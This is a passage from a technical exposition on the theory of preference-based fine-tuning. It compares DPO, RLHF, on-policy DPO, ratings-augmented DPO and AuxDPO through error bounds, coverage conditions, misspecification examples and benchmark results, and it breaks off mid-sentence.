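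That factor makes the guarantee weak. For a class of a million policies with $\alpha=0.05$, guaranteeing a root-mean-square error of at most 0.5 takes about 117,000 comparisons when $R=1$ and about 300 billion when $R=4$. The larger number is pessimistic, since the variance for a single pair grows only like $e^{a}$. But according to Viano and colleagues, every known guarantee for methods that use only rankings grows exponentially with the reward range, and other researchers conjecture that offline methods cannot avoid this.

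The restriction on implicit differences rules out the infinite values that unanimous labels produce. The bound also depends on the size of the policy class through $\log|\Pi|$. If a tabular policy has separate parameters for every pair, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to the number of pairs, so adding new pairs with one label each does not reduce the bound.

The bound also averages over the pairs that the sampler draws. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1, a pair that makes up one thousandth of the draws can still have an error of about 3.2.

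Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study the case in which the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. With high probability, the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\alpha)}{n}},$$

where $\theta^*$ contains the true weights, $C$ is a constant and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences within the compared pairs. The square of the left-hand side is the mean squared difference error on those pairs. If a feature has the same value for both answers in every pair, its weight can be arbitrarily wrong without affecting this error.

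An accurate fit on the data therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that in some problems, always choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in average reward, however many comparisons the dataset has. For example, suppose that C's true reward is 1 lower than A's, and that C appears in only one comparison, against A. C wins with probability 0.269, and if it does, its fitted reward rises as far as the limits on the weights allow. The policy then chooses C, and more labels on other pairs do not correct the mistake.

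Their remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated reward of answers that the data represent poorly. Under the same coverage assumption, the resulting policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$.

### How coverage carries the bound to other answers

To extend the bound beyond the dataset, Viano and colleagues compare a policy $\pi$ with the distribution $\pi_{\text{data}}$ that generated the dataset's answers. They use the concentrability coefficient

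$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}.$$

It equals 1 if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that are rare in the dataset. It is about 81 for a policy that gives 90% of its probability to an answer that makes up 1% of the data.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the data to a policy multiplies the root-mean-square error by at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$. In this example, an error of 0.1 on the data allows an average error of 0.9 on the policy's own answers. The shortfall in the penalised objective is at most the average difference error between answers from the optimal and the learned policy, so

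$$V^*-V^{\pi} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{C^{\max}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\delta^2]}.$$

Here $C^{\max}$ is the largest coefficient of any policy in the class. The bound must use the largest because nobody knows in advance which policy training will return.

Adding a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, can remove this dependence on the worst policy. When the reference policy generated the data, this divergence equals $(C^{\pi}-1)/2$, so it penalises poor coverage directly. With this penalty, only the optimal policy's coefficient appears in the bound. However, Viano and colleagues report that the penalty can make training numerically unstable.

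*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter measure, the largest ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over all prompts and answers. Its global coverage condition requires a single finite bound on this ratio for every policy in the class. If the class includes, for each possible answer, a policy that always gives that answer, the bound must be at least the number of possible answers. For texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that number is about $10^{470}$.

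Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee convergence to the optimal policy, while RLHF needs only local coverage. RLHF samples answers from the policy during training and penalises those that the reference policy would rarely give. DPO's loss uses only answers from the dataset, so it does not measure how much probability has moved to answers outside it.

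Local coverage can still be poor. Song and colleagues calculate that the ratio can be as large as $e^{\varepsilon/\pi(y\mid x)}$ for a policy with a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=1$ and an answer that the policy gives with probability 0.1, this is about 22,000. Their guarantee for RLHF is therefore useful only if the coefficient is reasonably small.

### A policy that fits the labels but not the objective

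A counterexample shows that global coverage is necessary, and a version of the three-answer example can illustrate it. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives C. Beta is 1, and raters supply unlimited labels comparing A and B, which determine only the ratio of those two answers' probabilities.

The earlier policy with probabilities of 0.066, 0.034 and 0.900 for A, B and C therefore still has the correct difference between A and B and the lowest possible training loss. But it gives C a probability of 0.9, where the reference policy gives zero, so its KL divergence is infinite and its value under the penalised objective is minus infinity, however good C is.

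A language model normally gives every text nonzero probability, so the divergence would be finite in practice. If C's reference probability were one in a million, the same policy would have a KL divergence of about 12, compared with about 0.05 for the optimal policy for A and B alone. The labels would still provide no basis for choosing between the two policies.

Song and colleagues built on an argument by Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* According to Song and colleagues, DPO also chooses an answer that RLHF gives zero probability in the earlier construction, which shows that RLHF's solutions are a subset of DPO's. However, that construction relies on labels that never vary and on arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. Song and colleagues require bounded rewards, so infinite reward differences can't explain the failure.

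Their theorem shows that DPO's loss permits such a policy, but a training run may never reach it. With a tabular softmax, a label comparing A and B raises one of their parameters and lowers the other by the same amount, while C's parameter stays the same. If C starts with zero probability, it stays at zero. If all three answers start at one third, A, B and C end training with probabilities of 0.448, 0.230 and 0.321, so C loses a little probability.

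C can gain probability in such a run, but only to a limited extent. Because the changes to the two parameters cancel, the ratio of C's probability to the combined probability of A and B can grow by at most a factor of

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{2\sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}}.$$

With reference probabilities of 0.09 for A and 0.90 for B, this factor is about 1.7. Tabular gradient descent therefore avoids the extreme counterexample but still cannot learn C's reward. If C's true reward is 0, as in the original example, the optimal policy would reduce C's probability from one third to 0.196, not 0.321.

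### How training moves probability to other answers

A language model lacks this protection because its answers share parameters. Training can therefore lower the probability of both answers in a pair and raise the probability of an answer nobody compared, even while the learned reward difference between the pair becomes correct. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred answer's probability.

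A log-linear policy with two features illustrates the mechanism. The reference policy is uniform, beta is 0.5, and the true reward is 0.5 times the first feature minus 2.5 times the second. Raters compare only answers A and B, but the number of labels is unlimited.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Learned reward relative to B | Optimal probability | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
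| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.114 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.259 | 0.042 |
| C | (3, 1) | −1 | 1.5 | 0.035 | 0.844 |

A and B differ only in the first feature, so training learns that feature's weight correctly and leaves the second weight at zero. The learned reward difference between A and B is therefore correct. But C has a large value of the first feature, and the labels contain no evidence that the second feature lowers the reward, so C ends up with 84% of the probability. A's probability falls from 0.333 to 0.114, although A won most of its comparisons.

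The policy class in this example can represent the true reward, and more varied comparisons would correct the error. Comparing B with C would be enough, because it would make the second weight identifiable.

The same shift in probability can also be desirable. If the second feature didn't affect the true reward, C would really be worth 1.5, and the learned policy would be optimal. Song and colleagues use this case to explain why training often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected answers. When the data contain only mediocre answers but cover the relevant features, the policy can extrapolate to better answers outside the dataset. A fall in the preferred answer's probability therefore doesn't show whether the policy has improved.

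The shift was harmful in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, where the model became less likely to refuse. In most training pairs both answers were refusals, so only a minority of labels compared a refusal with a compliant answer. The implicit reward differences between refusals could have been correct despite the shift.

Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) to limit such shifts. It keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, estimated from the policy's own unlabelled answers. They report that HyPO had a higher GPT-4 win rate than DPO on Reddit summaries and a smaller KL divergence. The penalty can prevent the policy from putting most of its probability on an answer that the reference policy almost never gives, but unlabelled answers can't supply the missing reward differences.

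### Sample sizes for DPO and RLHF

Even with adequate coverage, DPO and RLHF can need different amounts of data. Nika and colleagues compare them by bounding the policy's shortfall in reward when the reward is linear in $d_R$ features and the policy is log-linear in $d_P$ features. The table omits constants, logarithms and the term for the KL penalty.

| Source of shortfall | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
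| Limited data | $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ | $d_P/(\beta n)$ |
| Stopping after $t$ steps | $(1-1/n)^t + e^{-t}/\beta$ | $(1/\beta)(1-\beta/n)^t$ |

If both have the same number of features, $d$, DPO's data term is smaller once $n$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold is 100 comparisons per feature. Nika and colleagues note that large language models usually have fewer comparisons than parameters, which favours RLHF.

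Raising beta reduces DPO's data term but keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, which may lower the reward. The best compromise sets beta in proportion to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ and gives a total shortfall of the same order. With a million comparisons, 100 reward features and 10,000 policy features, the bounds are then 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for RLHF. RLHF's bound is smaller because it first estimates the reward function, which has fewer features than the policy.

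Nika and colleagues also argue that RLHF can avoid the compromise by setting beta to zero. This is safe only with good coverage. Their full bound for RLHF includes a factor that grows when the compared answers barely differ in some reward features, which is consistent with the failures Zhu and colleagues prove for policies without a penalty.

The terms for stopping early describe convergence to the weights that best fit the dataset, which can differ from the weights that generated the labels, so more training steps can't remove the error from limited data. The guaranteed convergence is also slow. With 10,000 comparisons and beta at 0.1, the bound takes about 69,000 steps to halve for DPO and about 6,900 for RLHF's reward model. If beta shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the best compromise requires, the factor that multiplies DPO's bound at each step approaches 1 even faster as the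 dataset grows.

### New labels on the current policy's answers

Coverage can improve during training if raters label answers from the current policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses a simple version of this procedure. In each round, the current policy generates $n$ pairs of answers, raters label them, and DPO fits a new policy to only that round's labels. The implicit reward always uses the original reference policy.

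The policies are log-linear, with weights $\theta$ that describe the change from the reference policy, and the optimal weights $\theta^*$ have a size of at most $R$. The analysis measures coverage with a coefficient $C(\rho)$. This is the smallest number such that, for every policy within a distance $\rho$ of the optimum, the features' variance in any direction under the optimal policy is at most $C(\rho)$ times their variance in that direction under the nearby policy. The coefficient equals 1 at the optimum and grows like $e^{2\rho}$ in the worst case.

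If the weights are within $\rho_k$ of the optimum after $k$ rounds, the next batch reduces the guaranteed distance to approximately

$$\rho_{k+1} = \sqrt{\frac{c\,C(\rho_k)}{n}},$$

where $c$ collects the remaining constants and logarithms. A better policy generates more informative comparisons, which in turn produce a better policy. The table follows this formula from a starting distance of 3, with worst-case coverage and $c/n=0.002$. The last column uses the same total number of labels, but all on answers from the reference policy.

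| Batches | Distance with the current policy's answers | Distance with the reference policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.519 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.449 |

Under these assumptions, with answers from the reference policy, it would take about 365 batches to reach a distance of 0.047. The on-policy distance then stops falling because each fit uses only its latest batch. Batches must also be large enough for the guaranteed distance to start falling. With $c/n=0.03$, it would be about 3.5 after one round, larger than at the start.

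The main theorem puts these effects together. For a batch size above a threshold proportional to $C(R)$, and with beta of order $1/R$, the squared distance after $K$ rounds is at most

$$\max\left\{\tilde O\!\left(\frac{R^2}{n}\right),\; R^2\eta^{2K}\right\},$$

where $\tilde O$ hides logarithms and factors that do not depend on $R$ or $n$. The first term is the statistical error of a single batch, and the second shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The decay factor $\eta$ can be any number between 0 and 1, but a smaller one requires larger batches.

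This theorem limits the difference error on every pair, including pairs that nobody has compared. Feature vectors have a length of at most 1, so each difference error is at most $2\beta$ times the distance between the weights. The stronger conclusion requires the extra assumption that the features vary in every direction under the optimal policy. Without it, some of the weights might be impossible to learn from the current policy's answers.

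To reach a distance of $\varepsilon$, on-policy DPO needs a total number of labels of order

$$\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\},$$

up to logarithms, while offline DPO needs at least about $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$. Both pay for precision with a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$, but only offline DPO multiplies this factor by the initial coverage coefficient. With $R=3$, $C(R)=400$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, these formulas give 3,600 and 160,000 labels before constants.

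The offline limit applies to any method that uses only labelled pairs from the reference policy. The proof uses a reference policy that puts most of its probability on very few answers, although the optimal policy is nearly uniform. Most labels then contain little information about the other answers, and changing the loss can't recover what is missing. New data can supply this information, which is a separate benefit from the faster optimisation that Shi and colleagues obtain by reweighting pairs whose label probabilities are known.

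The required batch size also changes during training. Early batches must be large because coverage is poor, and the final batch must be large for precision, but the batches in between can be smaller. If coverage improves quickly enough as the policy approaches the optimum, the number of rounds needed with shrinking batches followed by a large final one depends on $R$ but not on $\varepsilon$.

Another version removes the dependence on coverage by drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution designed to keep the largest prediction variance small. Two rounds are then enough, with about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels per round. However, the guarantee holds on average under the optimal policy instead of for every pair. Constructing the distribution also requires a separate calculation for every prompt, which is a serious obstacle for a language model.

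These results assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the intended rewards. If an AI system supplies the labels, the policy learns that system's preferences. The policy class must also contain the optimal policy, since even full coverage cannot correct a class that cannot express the true reward. If $\beta$ is not of order $1/R$, the bounds gain another factor that grows exponentially with $\beta R$.

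### Adding ratings to the labels

A rating of each answer can show how much better the preferred answer is, which a single label cannot. Viano and colleagues add rating differences to DPO in a method called ratings DPO (RDPO). Let $M$ be the policy's log-probability margin relative to the reference policy and $\Delta_{\text{rating}}$ the preferred answer's rating minus the rejected answer's. The loss for one pair is

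$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta M-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta_{\text{rating}}\right),$$

where a smaller $\beta_1$ gives the ratings more influence.

The learned reward is a weighted average of the rating and a reward fitted to the labels, with weight $w=\beta/(\beta+\beta_1)$ on the rating. Let $E_{\text{label}}$ be the bound on DPO's mean squared difference error and $E_{\text{rating}}$ the mean squared difference error of the ratings on the sampled pairs. Squaring the combined error and applying $(u+v)^2\le 2u^2+2v^2$ gives a bound of

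$$2\left[(1-w)^2E_{\text{label}}+w^2E_{\text{rating}}\right].$$

The best weight is $w=E_{\text{label}}/(E_{\text{label}}+E_{\text{rating}})$, which yields

$$\frac{2\,E_{\text{label}}\,E_{\text{rating}}}{E_{\text{label}}+E_{\text{rating}}} \;\le\; 2\min\{E_{\text{label}},E_{\text{rating}}\}.$$

If $E_{\text{label}}$ is 0.4 and $E_{\text{rating}}$ is 0.1, the best weight is 0.8 and the bound is 0.16. This is much lower than the bound for labels alone but higher than the error of the ratings alone. The factor of 2 allows for errors that reinforce each other. If the errors were uncorrelated, the combined mean squared error would be at most 0.08. The result uses DPO's worst-case bound, which may be far above its actual error, so it does not prove that RDPO beats DPO on a given dataset.

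The ratings also change the multiplier in the implicit reward. RDPO's combined reward equals $(1-w)\beta$ times the policy's log-ratio to the reference policy, up to a constant for each prompt. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $w = 0.8$, the correct multiplier is 0.02, so using 0.1 would make the reward differences five times too large.

Nobody knows the two errors in practice, so Viano and colleagues chose $\beta_1 = 0.1$ by tuning it on one model. With $\beta$ also at 0.1, this gives labels and ratings equal weight. They swapped the ratings of preferred and rejected answers in up to 30% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. Performance barely changed with $\beta_1$ at 0.1 but fell quickly with $\beta_1$ at 0.025, which raises the weight on the ratings to 0.8.

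A second method, ML-RDPO, adds a squared error between the implicit difference and the rating difference to the ordinary DPO loss. It assumes that each rating difference equals the true one plus normally distributed noise with variance $v$. Averaging can remove this noise, so the error from the ratings shrinks as $1/N$, while a fixed error in RDPO's ratings does not shrink. In the proof's bound, a factor of at most $2R^2+4v$ can replace DPO's $16R^2e^{4R}$. With $R=4$ and $v=1$, these factors are 36 and about 2.3 billion. The gain depends on unbiased ratings, because averaging over more data does not remove a rater's consistent preference for long answers.

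ML-RDPO can also use datasets in which only some pairs have ratings. Viano and colleagues found that it performed better than DPO on Mistral-7B when only half the training pairs had ratings. Across three base models and two benchmarks, RDPO had the highest win rate against GPT-4 in three of the six tests. These win rates do not measure the difference error.

Ratings also do not solve the coverage problem. The guarantees for both methods still multiply the error on the sampled pairs by $C^{\max}$, because a more accurate estimate of the reward difference between two answers gives no direct information about a third answer that nobody has rated or compared.

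## Policies that cannot express the true reward

Even with unlimited labels on every pair, DPO cannot learn the true reward differences if no setting of the model's parameters produces them. The policy class is then misspecified, meaning that no policy in it matches the process that generated the labels. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that DPO then converges to a compromise between the pairs, which depends on how often raters compare each one. In the paper's main example, training on perfect data makes the best answer less likely.

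### What a limited number of parameters can express

Suppose there are $m$ prompt-answer pairs and the policy has $d$ parameters. Each parameter setting produces a list of $m$ implicit rewards, and these lists form a surface with at most $d$ dimensions in an $m$-dimensional space. Unlike a tabular policy, a language model with eight billion parameters cannot express every reward function, because even the 100-token answers to a single prompt far outnumber its parameters.

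Almost every conceivable reward function therefore lies off the surface. But counting dimensions does not show how far the true reward is from the surface. Human preferences are not arbitrary, and a large network may come close to expressing them. The paper does not measure this distance for any language model.

### DPO as a weighted projection

In the average DPO loss on a pair, only the KL divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities depends on the policy. If raters compare answers $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$ a total of $n(x,y,y')$ times, minimising the population loss therefore selects

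$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{\hat r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(a)\,\|\,\sigma(b)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express, and $a$ and $b$ are the true and implicit reward differences for the pair. DPO thus projects the true reward onto $\mathcal{R}$, using a distance that weights each pair by its number of comparisons.

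If the true reward is on the surface, every term can be zero and the weights do not matter. Otherwise some error must remain, and the weights determine where. At the minimum, every parameter $\theta_j$ satisfies

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\,\big[\sigma(b)-\sigma(a)\big]\,\frac{\partial b}{\partial \theta_j} = 0.$$

The gaps between predicted and true label probabilities only have to cancel in this sum, so a policy with few parameters can satisfy the condition even if its error is large on every pair.

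### Perfect data that demote the best answer

The paper's example has one prompt, three answers and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$. The reference policy has $\theta=0$ and gives each answer a probability of one third.

| Answer | True reward | Probability proportional to | Implicit reward, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | $e^{-\theta}$ | $-a$ |
| Middle | 1 | $e^{\theta}$ | $a$ |
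| Worst | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column uses $a=\beta\theta$. Raising the reward of Middle lowers the reward of Best by the same amount, so no value of $a$ ranks all three answers correctly. A negative value puts Best first but Middle last, and a positive value puts Middle first and Best last.

A squared-error approximation, which the paper does not use, gives a simple formula for the compromise. It replaces each KL divergence with the squared difference error. Writing $n_{BM}$, $n_{BW}$ and $n_{MW}$ for the numbers of comparisons between the answers with those initials, the quantity to minimise is

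$$n_{BM}(1+2a)^2 + n_{BW}(2+a)^2 + n_{MW}(1-a)^2,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$a = \frac{n_{MW}-2n_{BM}-2n_{BW}}{4n_{BM}+n_{BW}+n_{MW}}.$$

With equal counts, $a=-3/6=-0.5$, which favours Best. With 5 comparisons of Best and Middle, 5 of Best and Worst, and 50 of Middle and Worst, $a=30/75=0.4$, which favours Middle. In this approximation, the reversal happens whenever more than two thirds of the comparisons are between Middle and Worst.

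The paper's simulations use the logistic loss and give similar results.

| Comparisons (BM, BW, MW) | $a$ from squared error | Published $\theta$ for DPO | Published probabilities (Best, Middle, Worst) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.5 | −0.43 | 0.48, 0.21, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.21, 0.47, 0.32 | 0.895 |

The paper does not state beta for these runs, but minimising the population loss with beta set to 1 gives −0.426 and 0.401, which match the published values. The squared-error formula is less accurate for equal counts because the logistic function is flatter at large reward differences.

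In the second row, DPO makes the policy worse than the reference policy, which has an average true reward of 1. IPO also reverses the order in that row, with $\theta$ at 0.10.

Limited data and incomplete training cannot explain this failure. The loss uses the true label probabilities, as if raters had given unlimited labels, and the counts serve only as weights. The result describes the exact minimum of the loss, so more training steps or another optimiser would not change it. Raters compare all three pairs. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, so no policy can give any answer more than three times its reference probability. The global coverage condition of Song and colleagues therefore holds, but it is not sufficient for DPO to find the optimal policy.

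The paper's proof assumes a large beta because it replaces the curved surface of implicit rewards with a flat approximation. But in this example, implicit reward differences are exactly linear in $\theta$, so the same $a$ minimises the loss for every beta. Beta affects only how far the probabilities move.

### Pairs drawn from the reference policy

RLHF with the true reward could not have lowered the average reward. Its objective is the average reward minus a penalty, and the penalty is zero for the reference policy. Any policy with a higher objective than the reference policy must therefore have a higher average reward.

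When beta is large, the best policy stays near the reference policy, and the paper derives an approximate formula for it. In the example, let $f$ be −1 for Best, 1 for Middle and 0 for Worst, which is how a small increase in $\theta$ changes their log-probabilities. RLHF's solution is then

$$a_{\mathrm{RLHF}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(r,f)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}(f)} = \frac{-1/3}{2/3} = -0.5,$$

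where the covariance and variance are over answers drawn from the reference policy. This is the slope in an ordinary regression of the true reward on $f$.

The squared-error approximation to DPO gives the same value when the counts are equal. This is because, if both answers in each pair come independently from the reference policy, the mean squared error in the reward differences is twice the variance of the gap between the true and implicit rewards. Minimising that variance is the same regression. For small reward differences and large beta, DPO and RLHF therefore agree even when the policy class is misspecified, as long as the pairs come from the reference policy.

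The reversal therefore depends on sampling answers from a distribution other than the reference policy. The paper's general set-up draws both answers from the reference policy, which would produce equal counts in this example, but the example uses counts chosen separately. This mismatch is common in practice. The paper's language-model tests train three different models on one public dataset, whose answers cannot match the distributions of all three reference policies.

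In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk about the same work, Gopalan (2025) warns that such failures are hard to anticipate because they depend on the preference data. The example supports this, since the loss on each pair looks the same whether the sampler draws that pair often or rarely.

### How AuxDPO absorbs the inexpressible part

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds an auxiliary variable $u(x,y)$ to each implicit reward during training. The loss on a labelled pair becomes

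$$-\log\sigma\Big(\big[\hat r(x,y_w)+u(x,y_w)\big]-\big[\hat r(x,y_l)+u(x,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

Without a restriction, the auxiliary variables could explain every label and the policy would have no reason to change. AuxDPO therefore requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[u(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0,$$

where the gradient describes how each parameter would change the answer's log-probability at the reference policy. The condition makes $u$ uncorrelated with every small change the policy can make. When beta is large, adding such a $u$ to the reward does not change RLHF's solution.

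The true reward can always be split into a part that the policy can express near the reference policy and a part that satisfies this condition. With enough comparisons, the sum of the two parts fits all the labels exactly, regardless of how the comparisons are divided among the pairs. The expressible part then gives RLHF's solution.

In the example, the condition requires $u$ to be equal for Best and Middle. The true rewards of 2 and 1 then give $-a+u=2$ and $a+u=1$, so $a=-0.5$ and $u=1.5$ for both, while $u$ is zero for Worst. The paper's simulations give $\theta=-0.50$ for both sets of counts, with an average reward of 1.20.

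However, AuxDPO does not recover the true reward differences in the policy itself. The following differences come from the values of $a$ above, with DPO trained on the unequal counts.

| Reward difference | True | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus Middle | 1 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Best minus Worst | 2 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Middle minus Worst | 1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

According to the paper, AuxDPO maintains the correct ordering, but its published policy places only Best correctly, giving Worst a probability of 0.30 and Middle 0.19. On the 60 comparisons, DPO's implicit reward is higher for the truly better answer in 50 cases, and AuxDPO's in 10. AuxDPO produces the better policy, but that policy is the worse scoring model for these data.

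Adding $u$ back to the implicit reward restores the true differences. But AuxDPO stores a separate $u$ for each answer in the training data, so this correction isn't available for new answers.

### The large-beta assumption

AuxDPO is guaranteed to come within any given tolerance of RLHF's solution if $\beta$ is large enough. The proof relies on the parameters moving a distance of order $1/\beta$, so the flat approximation to the surface becomes accurate as $\beta$ grows.

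At smaller values of beta, the approximation can miss much of the available improvement. In the three-answer example with beta at 1, maximising RLHF's objective exactly gives $\theta$ of about −1 and an average reward of 1.42, while AuxDPO gives −0.5 and 1.20. With beta at 10, the two values of $\theta$ are −0.053 and −0.050. The original DPO experiments used betas of 0.1 and 0.5, well outside the range in which the theory is reliable.

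The constraint on $u$ creates another difficulty for a language model. On the training data, it requires a weighted sum of gradient vectors, one for each answer, to be zero. Each vector has one component per trainable parameter. If the parameters greatly outnumber the answers, the vectors are usually linearly independent, so the constraint forces every $u$ to be zero.

The same argument implies that a large model can fit any pattern of small rewards on its training answers. Misspecification would then show up mainly on answers outside the training data. This probably applies to the largest model in the tests when all its parameters are trainable, since it has eight billion parameters and the public dataset has only about 340,000 pairs.

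For large models, AuxDPO replaces the exact constraint with a penalty computed separately for each batch, and adds a small term that rewards non-zero values of $u$. It also limits each $u$ to an absolute value of at most 1. The implementation multiplies $u$ by $\beta$, so the auxiliary variables can change a reward difference by at most $2\beta$, or 0.2 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The practical method therefore differs considerably from the one in the proof and can correct for only a small misspecification.

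### AuxDPO in language models

The paper tests AuxDPO on two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro contains about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, which the paper turns into preference pairs by treating the correct option as preferred to an incorrect one. RewardBench 2 contains about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected answers. One set of runs trains on 80% of a benchmark and tests on the rest. The other trains on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tests on the benchmark.

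The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the base model. Each cell gives the result for DPO, then AuxDPO.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, same benchmark | MMLU-Pro, UltraFeedback | RewardBench 2, same benchmark | RewardBench 2, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 57.1, 63.3 | 8.2, 14.3 | 56.0, 66.7 | 14.3, 32.4 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 39.6, 45.8 | 6.3, 12.5 | 77.2, 86.4 | 14.1, 43.3 |
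| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.1, 61.8 | 11.3, 22.2 | 55.1, 65.3 | −8.2, 18.4 |

AuxDPO beats DPO in all 12 comparisons, and its lead is often largest when the training and test data differ. But after training on UltraFeedback, IPO improves Llama3.2-1B by 14.6% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 12.5% for AuxDPO.

A separate test scores the answers that Llama3.1-8B generates for MMLU-Pro. The base model answers 25.4% of the questions correctly. Training on UltraFeedback raises this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro itself raises it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

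If misspecification causes DPO's disadvantage, DPO should fall further behind AuxDPO when fewer parameters can be trained. The paper varied the share of trainable parameters from 25% to 100%, and also tested training only the last layer or a small set of added weights. It reports that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in the two most restricted settings. This fits the explanation, but a restricted model may also benefit more from other effects of the auxiliary variables, such as changing each pair's effective margin.

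The table reports ranking accuracies, which do not test the implicit reward. The tests also do not measure the difference error or the distance between the true reward and the rewards the policy can express. The list of training settings leaves out beta, so readers cannot tell how far the runs departed from the theory. AuxDPO also reserved more memory than DPO, with 81 GiB compared with 26 GiB on most of the GPUs used for the eight-billion-parameter model.

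### Whether the reward model or the policy is too small

RLHF fits a reward model and then trains a policy, so it has two model classes that can be misspecified. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare RLHF with DPO according to which class is too small. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and judge each policy by the penalised objective under the true reward.

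| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No, and both classes express the same rewards | RLHF and DPO are equal |
| No | No, and one class expresses more rewards | Either can be better |

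The example for the second row uses the same family of implicit rewards, $-a$, $a$ and 0, and a uniform reference policy. The first two answers are now equally good, with a true reward of $r$, and the third is bad, with a reward of 0. Raters prefer each good answer to the other half the time. DPO matches this by setting $a$ to zero, and the errors on the other two pairs cancel by symmetry. The trained policy therefore stays equal to the reference policy, however bad the third answer is.

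RLHF can lower the probability of one good answer in order to suppress the bad one. Solving the RLHF problem for this family shows that this happens exactly when $r$ exceeds $3\beta$. With $r=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, RLHF gives almost all the probability to one good answer and reaches an objective of 0.890, compared with 0.667 for DPO. Unlike the earlier reversal, this gap arises with pairs drawn from the reference policy, but it requires a small $\beta$.

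RLHF's policy is better here, but its implied reward differences are less accurate. It implies a difference of 2 between two equally good answers and puts one of them 1 below the bad answer. The absolute errors in its three differences are 2, 2 and 0, compared with 1, 1 and 0 for DPO. So when the policy class is too small to express the true reward, a more accurate implicit reward doesn't guarantee a better policy.

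For the third row, Shi and colleagues move the restriction from the policy to the reward model. The reward model gives all three answers the same reward, so RLHF stays at the reference policy. DPO with a tabular policy finds the optimum. They suggest that a weak reward model also explains why DPO beat RLHF in one of the original DPO experiments.

When the reward model class and the policy class can express the same limited set of rewards, RLHF and DPO learn the same reward, because they fit the same labels with the same loss. RLHF's second stage then returns the policy that corresponds to that reward, which is the policy DPO has already learned.

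If the classes differ, a less accurate reward can produce a better policy. In one construction, the only available reward model scores the good answers 0.1 and −0.1 and the bad answer 0. The resulting policy achieves an objective value of 0.729, compared with 0.667 for DPO's uniform policy, even though DPO's reward differences have a lower mean squared error. Shi and colleagues' conclusion that better reward learning leads to better policies therefore fails if "better reward learning" means a smaller error in reward differences over all pairs.

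Some of the differences in the last row are tiny. For example, in the construction where a larger reward class makes RLHF worse than DPO, the gap in the objective is only about 0.000005. The theorem requires only that a gap exist, so it does not show how much a mismatch between the classes would matter in practice.

### What online DPO changes

Shi and colleagues derive a connection between RLHF and the difference error. At any policy, the gradient of the penalised objective equals $-1/(4\beta)$ times the gradient of

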